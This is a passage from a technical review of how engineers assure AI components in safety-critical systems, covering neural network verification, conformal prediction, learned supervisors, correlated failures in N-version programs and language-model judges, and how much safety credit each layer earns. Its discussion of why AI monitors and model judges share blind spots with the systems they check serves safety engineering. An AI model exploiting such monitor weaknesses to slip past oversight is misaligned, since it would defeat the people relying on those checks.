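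A proof is possible because each hidden node only calculates a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. Each node therefore has two cases, and the calculation is linear in both. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input x and two hidden nodes, which calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is the first minus the second. If x is positive or zero, the nodes give x and 0, so the output is x. If x is negative, they give 0 and −x, so the output is again x. Checking these two cases proves that the output equals the input for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

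An ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm splits a node into its two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the nodes settled all the others.

They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead. They also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, which took more than four and a half days of computing, but ran out of time on four others. For one network, they found an input on which it disagreed with the original table, and the designers planned to fix this by retraining. Simulation could not have given the same kind of evidence as the proofs, however many runs succeeded.

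One result shows how much the choice of property matters. The team expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which they report a result. They later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. That judgement may well be right, but the proof does not establish it.

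Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how far the tools have come since. Their test problems include the following:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a region |
| Learned safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays within its constraints, for every state in a range |
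| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties of the advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label survives changes to some or all pixels |

The safety certificates come closest to what a supervisor needs, because the property covers the whole range of states and includes the plant's behaviour. The image networks are far larger, but the properties proved for them are much weaker. Each property covers only tiny changes to one image, and a proof that the label stays the same does not show that the label is right. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

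Verification tools can also be wrong. In the competition's main track, the winning tool settled 2,575 cases with no recorded errors. The runner-up settled 2,437, but five of its results were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and that count rose to 17 when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences. Some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic and checked the accumulated rounding error, which increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

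When a verification tool finds an input that breaks a property, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. But the competition doesn't require a tool to provide a certificate, meaning a proof that others can check, when it reports that no such input exists. Kaulen and colleagues name certificates as a longer-term goal. Until engineers have them, the safety claim depends partly on the verification tool being correct.

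The proofs are also mostly about the network on its own. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a companion competition that examines networks inside a control loop, where each command changes the next input. For ACAS Xu, engineers would still have to show that an aircraft that follows its advice avoids the collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing analysis of the original table to do this.

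### Learned perception with a conventional rule

Formal methods cannot prove that a perception network recognises pedestrians correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that these methods can verify networks with few inputs, but that perception networks are too large and complex and have no formal specification. For example, no formula defines which arrays of pixels contain a person.

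Engineers can still limit the AI to perception. A network locates pedestrians, and a conventional rule determines whether to brake. Engineers can prove the rule correct, so the remaining doubt is about the detections. A wider braking margin can absorb small errors in distance, but it cannot help if the network misses a pedestrian. If the network fails to detect one in 1,000 pedestrians in time to brake, the supervisor's pfd for pedestrians cannot be lower than 10⁻³, even with a perfect rule.

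The difficulty of the perception task also matters. In this paper, Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector that selects a micro-ODD guard will probably need machine learning. If it does, they think direct evidence about such a simple component may be adequate. They don't make the same claim about the perception system that builds a car's full picture of the road.

The evidence for learned perception starts with the data. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, has six stages, in which engineers define the component's role in system safety, write safety requirements for the model, specify and collect the data, train the model, verify it, and integrate it into the system. Each stage adds arguments and evidence to the assurance case. The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

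For the drone with a downward camera that blocks descent when people are below, these might mean:

- **Relevance:** the images come from the same type of camera, at the heights from which the drone descends.
- **Completeness:** they cover every combination of light, surface, height and posture that the drone may meet.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are right, including for people who are partly hidden under trees.
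- **Balance:** rare but important cases, such as a person lying down at dusk, appear often enough for the model to learn them.

The amount of data needed to verify such requirements grows quickly. Four light levels, five surfaces, four heights and three postures give 240 combinations. To be 99% confident that the miss rate is below 1% in each of them, engineers would need 459 independent images per combination without a single miss, or about 110,000 in total, and 1% is a very modest target. AMLAS also requires verification data that the developers have not used, because a model can do well on images that influenced its design and badly on new ones. AMLAS makes gaps in the evidence easier to find, but it does not provide a failure rate.

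A model will also produce an answer for an image unlike any in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors estimate how different an input is from that data, so the supervisor can reject the model's answer and use the backup when the input is too unfamiliar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) argues that OOD detection is not a complete solution to safety assurance. A field of lavender may be unfamiliar to the drone but safe to land in. An image of a person in grey clothes on concrete may resemble many training images, and the model may still miss the person.

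The paper's alternative is to predict whether the system will soon break a safety rule. A deep learning model predicts the system's path, and the monitor calculates the margin by which that path satisfies the rule. If a robot must stay 2 m from a wall and its predicted closest approach is 2.6 m, the margin is 0.6 m. If the predicted closest approach is 1.5 m, the margin is −0.5 m, which means the robot is predicted to break the rule. This is more useful than knowing whether the input is unfamiliar. But the path predictor is also a trained model, so engineers still need evidence of how accurate it is in unfamiliar conditions.

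### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use for verifying, controlling and monitoring autonomous systems that contain learned components. The method is attractive for supervisors because it works with any model, however complicated.

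Suppose engineers want to know by how much a camera system overestimates the gap to a pedestrian. They measure the error in n calibration scenes that played no part in training, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they can accept a miss rate of α, the bound is the error at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scenes and an α of 1%, this is the 990th error. If that error is 0.8 m, the braking rule subtracts 0.8 m from every measured gap.

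If the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of falling in the first 990. This holds regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

For a miss rate of one in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration scenes, because with fewer the formula calls for a position beyond the end of the list of calibration scores. It therefore has the same problem as testing. A 99% bound also applies to each prediction separately, so a camera system that makes ten predictions a second could exceed it 360 times an hour on average.

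The guarantee is an average over all scenes. If one scene in ten is at night, a system with 99% coverage overall could have all its misses at night and so fail in 10% of night scenes. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but they need enough scenes from each group and have to know in advance which groups matter.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small, and the engineers could not tell this from the set itself. A stronger version of the guarantee applies to the particular set in use. If engineers take the largest error in the set as their bound, they need 459 scenes for 99% confidence that it covers 99% of future scenes, and 4,603 to cover 99.9% with the same confidence. The same calculation gives the 4,603 failure-free demands behind a pfd of 10⁻³.

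*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a general formula for this stronger guarantee, which requires

α > √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. With α and δ both at 1%, n has to exceed 23,000. The paper's main concern is a different problem, which is that a change of controller leads the system into different situations. Errors from the old situations may then no longer be representative. Its remedy is to increase the bound by an amount M that is at least as large as the change in the error. If engineers can show that a new controller adds at most 0.3 m of error, the 0.8 m margin becomes at least 1.1 m. The guarantee then depends on M, and for a pedestrian detector in a new city, it is hard to see how anyone could justify a value for it.

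A supervisor can cause such a shift itself. If it makes the car slow down earlier, the car will approach pedestrians at different speeds and distances from those in the calibration scenes.

Adaptive versions of the method update the bound during operation to try to cope with changing conditions. They increase it after a miss and decrease it slightly after a success, so that the long-run miss rate approaches the target. This requires the system to find out whether each prediction was right, and for a pedestrian detector the first sign of a miss could be a collision. Several misses can also occur in a row even when the long-run rate is good.

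Finally, the basic guarantee counts misses without regard to their size. Errors of 0.81 m and 30 m each count as one miss of the 0.8 m bound, though only the second is likely to kill someone. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach that takes the severity of misses into account when the data distribution is unknown and may change over time.

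### When a trained model makes the whole judgement

The remaining option also removes the explicit rule. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a model learns when to take control from an unverified aircraft controller and start a recovery. It consistently outperformed a human-designed switching rule in a high-fidelity flight simulator.

That result is a good reason to consider learned switching, since hand-written rules can be poor. But comparing the learned rule with another rule does not show how often the learned one fails. The recovery in the study was also final, so the model never had to decide when to hand control back. The paper leaves to future work a safety analysis of the whole system, in which the aircraft and the model act on each other over time.

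A learned supervisor is most tempting where nobody can write down the rule it should apply. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) assumes that safety is hard to specify. People watch a robot, possibly on video from a simulator, and stop each run when they think it becomes unsafe. The method learns from these stopping points and uses conformal prediction for calibration.

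This avoids the need for a formula, but the labels then define what counts as safe. If the people watching do not notice that a robot is blocking a fire exit, their labels give the supervisor no evidence that this is dangerous. The statistical guarantee covers agreement with the labellers, so it can be no better than their judgement. The labelled situations also come from one robot controller. A new controller may produce situations that nobody has labelled, so the supervisor would fail the replacement test for being AI-agnostic unless engineers repeated the calibration.

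Engineers can use a statistical monitor more safely if they let it control how much freedom the AI has, but base the safety claim on a verified backstop. Suppose a delivery robot sometimes drifts towards the edge of a raised path. Engineers set a recovery deadline of two seconds because, in 99% of the earlier drifts that the AI corrected, it did so within that time. If the robot is still off course at the deadline, the statistical monitor slows it down. A separate, proven rule applies the brakes at the last point from which the robot can stop before the edge.

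If the two-second deadline is wrong, the robot either slows down too often and makes fewer deliveries, or gets closer to the edge than it should and relies on the backstop rule more often. The rule's proof doesn't depend on the deadline, so the rule still stops the robot in time. The extra AI layer that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for cars has a similar role, because the safety claim still rests on the emergency system.

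This works for the robot because a conventional sensor can measure the distance to the edge. If only a trained model can recognise the hazard, such as a pedestrian, there may be no verified backstop, and the safety claim then has to rest on the statistical evidence about perception.

### Perception by prediction

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also look for a kind of perception that engineers could assure. Conventional perception works from effect to cause, inferring from an image which objects produced it. This is inherently difficult because very different scenes can produce similar images. They also object that it prioritizes fleeting sensor data over the car's model of the world, which contains everything the car has worked out so far.

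They propose reversing the direction, so that the car uses its model to predict what the sensors will report next, compares the prediction with the actual readings, and adjusts the model to reduce future errors. They compare this to a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, but applied to more complex data. They take the idea from predictive processing, a theory of how human perception works.

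Suppose a car is approaching a parked van at 10 m/s, and its model puts the van 30 m away. The model predicts a distance of 29 m after 0.1 seconds. If the laser scanner measures 28.9 m, the car adjusts its model slightly. If the scanner measures 22 m, something has probably appeared in front of the van. Bloomfield and Rushby call a large error like this a surprise, and want it to trigger a slower, more deliberate process that looks for a better explanation. As long as the errors stayed small, the car would have continuous evidence that its model is accurate, which conventional perception does not provide.

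The Uber crash in Tempe shows why it might help for a system to keep its earlier predictions and check them against later observations. Such a system would have measured a growing error between where it predicted the woman would be and where she was. We don't know whether it would have reacted in time.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the architecture but present it as a long-term challenge, and they report no experiment with it. Several parts of the proposal need testing:

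- **Whether small errors mean that the model is right.** On a very dark road, the camera image may look much the same with or without a pedestrian. A model that omits her would then predict the image well.
- **Whether engineers can assure the predictor.** Predicting a laser distance is simple geometry. Predicting a camera image of a busy street would probably require a trained model, with the same problems of data and coverage as before.
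- **Where to set the threshold for a surprise.** A low threshold could cause constant false alarms from shadows and spray, and a high one could hide a real obstacle.
- **Whether the slower process is fast enough.** A car at 20 m/s travels 20 m during one second of deliberation, so it may need to start braking before it has found an explanation.

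## How much protection does a second AI channel add?

When a supervisor has to use trained perception, testing usually supports only a modest pfd. Engineers may hope to support a stronger claim by combining two modest channels. Suppose a car's driving AI and its learned supervisor each miss one dangerous situation in 10,000, and a crash happens only if both miss the same one. If the two fail independently, multiplying their pfds gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one crash in a hundred million dangerous situations. Bloomfield and Rushby give this calculation and call it simplistic because it requires that independence.

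The chance that both channels fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. The calculation assumes that this second number is still 10⁻⁴. If the supervisor misses one in ten of the situations that the driving AI misses, the combined pfd is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the estimate. The supervisor then cuts crashes tenfold, and even perfect performance in the situations that the driving AI already handles would not cut them further.

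### Why separate development is not enough

Research on this problem began with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such programs should fail together.

Imagine all the programs that teams might write from the specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on demand x. Later papers call this the difficulty of the demand. Now pick two programs at random:

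1. On a particular demand x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The teams worked separately, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over all demands, one program fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the estimate that assumes independence. A variance is never negative, so the real figure is at least as high, and the two are equal only if every demand is equally difficult. The same algebra applies to neural networks, where θ(x) is the proportion of possible trained networks that get input x wrong.

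Suppose each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴ on 99% of demands and with probability 0.1 on the other 1%, which are hard for both. Each channel then fails about 1.1 times in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 1.2 demands in a million. But both fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1² = 0.01, and 1% of demands are hard, so both fail about once in 10,000 demands, some 80 times the independent estimate. The second channel still cuts failures by a factor of 11. Almost all the remaining failures are on hard demands, so making both channels perfect on the easy 99% would hardly help.

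Knowing each channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is not enough to calculate how often both fail together. If 0.2% of demands were hard, and each channel failed independently on half of those, each would fail on about 11 in 10,000 demands overall. Both would fail together on about 5 in 10,000, so the second channel would only roughly halve the number of failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect hard demands to keep turning up on the road, because difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers work through them. They mention a Cruise robotaxi incident and ask whether any test set would have included pedestrians being thrown under the wheels. Two perception systems that had never processed such a case might well both get it wrong, even if different companies had built them.

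### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The formula describes an average over all possible pairs and doesn't specify how much difficulty varies in real software. Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

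Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed between programs so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 cases with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 when 2.33 would have been enough.

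Their results also show how much depends on the particular pair:

| Programs | Failures of each in a million cases | Failures together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 8 | 936 and 323 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 20 and 3 | 936 and 2,297 | 325 | 2 |
| 22 and 3 | 9,656 and 2,297 | 52 | 22 |
| 20 and 9 | 936 and 53 | 0 | 0.05 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, although they were written at different universities. A system that needed only one of these two programs to be right would have failed as often as program 8 alone. Pairing program 20 with program 9 would have avoided every failure in the million cases. All these programs had passed their 200 acceptance tests, so ordinary testing would not have shown which pairing was better.

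Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

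The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that the problem was small, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They also claimed that their own experiment had produced different results.

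In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided more often than chance. Counting identical faults can miss coincident failures that different faults cause. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. They also cited a NASA-led project at four universities, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs and 921,000 cases and, by their account, also found that failures were not independent.

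On independence, Knight and Leveson have the better of the argument, since their critics had no test of their own to set against two rejections. Whether professional teams with a stricter process would share fewer failures is a fair question that the student programs can't settle. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, later still described fault correlation as a debatable topic. (Lyu had been one of the critics.)

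Both sides' evidence suggests that diversity helps. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, a single program failed on average in 0.0007 of cases, and a vote among three failed in 0.00004, an improvement of about 18 times. In the NASA project, the improvement was about 30 times. But if the programs in Knight and Leveson's trios had failed independently, the trios would have failed in about one in a million cases. The actual rate was nearly 40 times that.

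### Language models make similar mistakes

Few people outside safety-critical industries used N-version programming, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started experimenting with them again. Extra models can also check answers cheaply. The benefit depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap.

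*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate. The correlation between accurate models complicates the choice of a supervisor, because the most accurate models are the obvious candidates. Part of the agreement may arise simply because some wrong answers are closer to the right one, and accurate models are more likely to pick those.

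This measure does not give a joint pfd, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. It is most relevant to designs that compare two outputs and call the backup when they differ. Two different wrong answers would trigger the backup, but two identical wrong answers would go through.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is about models that judge other models or label their training data. Its similarity measure, CAPA, also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models assign to each answer. The worry is that a judge that resembles the model it judges is likely to accept that model's mistakes as correct.

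If the supervisor is an exact copy of the model it checks, with the same input and settings, it makes the same mistakes and adds no protection. Engineers can ask the copy whether a plan is dangerous instead of asking it to write the plan, and this may well catch slips. But if the model has never learned that two cleaning products react to give off a toxic gas, it lacks that knowledge in both roles.

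Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language-model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

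A correlation of 0.21 sounds low, but it matters a great deal when failures are supposed to be rare. If two judges each err with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Error rate of each judge | Both err, if independent | Both err, with a correlation of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

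At this correlation of 0.21, the second judge errs in at least 21% of the cases where the first does, however low the error rates are. Adding it can therefore reduce the errors that get past the first judge by at most a factor of about five. Averaging the scores of ten judges with this correlation is equivalent to averaging those of only about three and a half independent judges. But the correlation was measured on ordinary judging tasks, and it could be higher or lower for rare, dangerous failures.

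Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting method. This seems sensible for everyday evaluation, but a safety claim would need a far larger set. By the same calculation as for a single supervisor, 99% confidence in a joint pfd below 10⁻⁵ would take about 460,000 demands without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that validating independence is infeasible, although engineers can gain modest confidence in it and look for signs that it is absent.

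Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort. A second decision model, from another vendor, also had correlated errors on six of the seven panels with ordered scores. But an "error" here is a disagreement with human raters, so some of the shared errors may come from the raters' unstated conventions. The study included only two decision models, and its data could not separate the possible causes.

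### What different data, sensors and tasks can change

The Eckhardt–Lee result assumes that both channels come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller removed that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which lets the teams use different methods. Each channel then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θA, θB)

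The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It is negative if A's hard demands tend to be easy for B and vice versa, in which case the pair does better than independent channels would.

For example, suppose a camera system fails on one in ten demands in deep darkness, a radar system fails on one in ten demands among metal clutter, and each fails on one in 10,000 otherwise. If 1% of demands are dark, another 1% are cluttered and none are both, the two fail together about twice in ten million demands, which is about a sixth of the rate given by multiplying their overall failure rates. Now suppose one demand in 1,000 is hard for both systems, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and each system fails on one in ten of these. The joint failure rate rises to about one in 100,000, roughly 50 times what it was. The value of the second sensor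 therefore depends mostly on a small group of demands that engineers may not have thought of.

Evidence about real differences between channels is uneven:

| What differs | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Programmers | Knight and Leveson found that common faults crossed between the two universities |
| Developer or base architecture of a language model | Errors are less correlated than between related models, but still correlated |
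| Kind of judge | Errors stayed correlated in a study of two decision models |
| Training data and design of perception systems | Combined systems are more reliable than their members, according to work that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, but engineers can't tell how much a particular pair gains |
| Sensors | Bloomfield and Rushby argue that separate sensors should improve safety, but do not measure the effect |
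| Task | A supervisor that only detects obstacles has an easier task than one that classifies them, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that assuring it is still hard |

The physical argument for a second channel is clearest when it uses different sensors from the first. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that nuclear plants already use protection channels that measure different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. They also report that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have been used very heavily, apparently with no critical failure where the diversity applied. In 2008, however, an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because a poor algorithm with no diverse backup mishandled false spikes in the data on the wing's angle to the airflow.

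A second channel also adds its own false interventions. If either of two channels can stop the car, and each stops it wrongly once in 1,000 decisions, the car could make up to two false stops per 1,000. Requiring both to agree before the car stops would remove many of these, but then a miss by either channel would be enough to cause a crash.

### The "possibly perfect" channel

Two AI channels will both certainly fail sometimes, so the protection the second adds depends on whether they fail at the same time. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by pairing a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no relevant fault.

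The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim they were fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it has no design fault that could make its safety function fail.

Let A be the complex channel, with a pfd of p. Let q be the probability that B, the simple channel, is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

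1. The system fails only if both A and B fail. If B is perfect, the system does not fail.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. The system's pfd is therefore at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, which is p × q.

With a p of 10⁻³ and a q of 10⁻², the result is 10⁻⁵.

This calculation also multiplies two probabilities, but it needs a much weaker kind of independence. With two fallible channels, a failure of A is evidence that the demand is hard, which makes a failure of B more likely. But whether B contains a fault was settled when engineers built it, so it doesn't depend on conditions such as a dark road or heavy rain. A fault in B might cause failures on exactly the demands where A fails, but the second step already assumes that it does.

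In the earlier example, each AI channel failed 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, and the pair failed once in 10,000. Replacing the second AI channel with a simple one that has a 99% chance of being perfect lowers the bound on the pair's failure rate to about 1.1 in 100,000, however the hard demands are distributed. The simple channel gives more protection here because a perfect channel helps on every demand, even though a 1% chance of imperfection may look like a weaker claim than a pfd of 10⁻³.

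The 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities. For a fleet that meets 10,000 dangerous situations a year, it means an expected 0.1 crashes a year. But if the simple channel is perfect, the fleet will have no crashes from design faults, and if it isn't, every vehicle has the same fault and the fleet could have up to ten a year.

### Uncertainty about the two numbers

Assessors don't know p or q exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If they see A fail in testing, they may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so become less sure that B is perfect. Suppose they think two cases are equally likely. In one, p is 0.2 × 10⁻³ and q is 0.2 × 10⁻². In the other, p is 1.8 × 10⁻³ and q is 1.8 × 10⁻². The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the 10⁻⁵ given by multiplying the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and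 colleagues address this problem for a channel they call "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

Littlewood and Rushby handle such links by adding a probability C that something common to both channels defeats them together. The pfd is then at most about

C + p × q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with a recommended limit on claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. With the earlier numbers, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels would soon stop reducing the total by much. If p and q were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

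An incident in 2005 shows what C has to cover. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but the one it selected could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both control computers had failed. The same wrong assumption about what counted as a healthy computer had disabled both the fuel control and its monitor, so even a perfect program inside the monitor would have made no difference.

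Assessors who prefer to state their confidence in each number can use the method in Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that p is below 10⁻³ and 95% confident that q is below 10⁻², they can be 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁵. The two beliefs don't have to be independent. But the method leaves a 10% doubt about how bad the system might be, so it doesn't produce an overall pfd.

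The value of q is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think that values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a thoroughly analysed channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure of B in final testing would also invalidate the claim. They say that engineers must then replace the whole channel, because the failure shows that it is imperfect.

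This argument rarely applies to a learned supervisor. It might apply to a small network if engineers could prove that the network meets a complete safety property for every possible input. But everyone expects a pedestrian detector to miss some pedestrians, so q is 1 and the bound is the pfd of the primary channel. Any further reduction has to come from evidence about how often the two channels fail together.

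## Which layer should carry the safety claim?

Many AI systems have several layers of protection. A self-driving car might have a learned driver, a second AI that checks the driver's plans, and conventional emergency braking underneath. If the manufacturer claims fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers must decide how much of the risk reduction to attribute to each layer. The amount attributed to a layer in the assurance case is its assurance credit. A layer with no credit may still prevent many accidents, but the safety claim must hold even if that layer prevents none.

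The dispute is mostly about how much credit to give AI layers. Some engineers give them little or none and base the safety claim on conventional parts. Others want to justify credit for the AI itself through disciplined training or formal proof.

### Using AI safely

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) separates two aims that people often confuse. "Safe AI" requires the AI component itself to be safe, while "safe use of AI" requires the whole system to be safe, which engineers can often achieve without assuring the component.

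Their argument starts from the reason people want AI, which is usually to make a car drive more smoothly or a plant run more efficiently. Engineers have to manage safety along the way. If they make the AI responsible for safety too, they have to constrain it until they can assure it, which removes some of the capability they wanted. Even checking the AI's outputs removes some capability, because the monitor discards any action its rules don't accept, including some that are better than a conventional controller's.

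Winther and Fredriksen therefore recommend looking first for an architecture that needs little trust in the AI. They describe two ways of adding AI to a system that already works:

- **With a separate safety function.** A chemical plant has a conventional controller and an independent system that shuts it down in an emergency. Engineers add the AI and a monitor. In every control cycle, the monitor reads the state of the plant and decides whether the AI or the old controller acts next. The shutdown system stays as it was. If the AI performs badly, the plant may shut down too often, which Winther and Fredriksen treat as a reliability problem.
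- **Without one.** The old controller was also what kept the plant safe, so it and the monitor now have to support the whole claim. Engineers then need much the same argument as for Simplex, and it works only if the plant changes slowly enough for the handover.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend the same position more bluntly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They say that making AI "trustworthy" is intrinsically difficult and that attempts to do so typically provide little credible assurance. Engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works, but they don't understand a trained network that way. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the AI as an untrusted black box, check it from outside while it runs, and build in defence in depth, arranging the layers so that no single failure can cause an accident.

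The position is strongest when the hazard is easy to measure, as it is for the geofenced drone. The safety claim then rests on methods that engineers have used for decades.

The argument is weakest on perception. Winther and Fredriksen argue, for example, that a car's safety functions don't need AI. A cable in the road could keep the car in its lane, and simple rules applied to laser or radar readings could prevent collisions. But the cable works only on roads that have one, and simple rules cause the false and late braking described earlier. The two researchers concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that engineers who then can't assure it are stuck.

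Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that a guard may need AI to perceive its surroundings. They want such a guard to be diverse from the main software, and call for research into AI checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". For a pedestrian detector, that reliability would have to be demonstrated mainly by testing, which is also the main evidence available to people who want to count the AI's reliability towards the safety claim. On an open road, the two sides therefore disagree more about how much of the claim should depend on testing than about what kind of evidence to use.

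The argument for the plant with a separate shutdown system also has a gap. Winther and Fredriksen say that safety "will be as before" if the new parts can't interfere with the shutdown. But the accident rate also depends on how often the plant needs to shut down. If the shutdown system has a pfd of 10⁻³ and the old controller caused one demand a year, the plant could expect one accident in 1,000 years. If the AI causes one demand a week, the same shutdown system gives one accident in about 19 years. The monitor is meant to prevent such a rise, so part of the safety claim depends on the monitor. Operators can close this gap because they can count demands and would soon notice the change, but reliability and safety are harder to separate than Winther and Fredriksen suggest.

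### Earning credit for the AI

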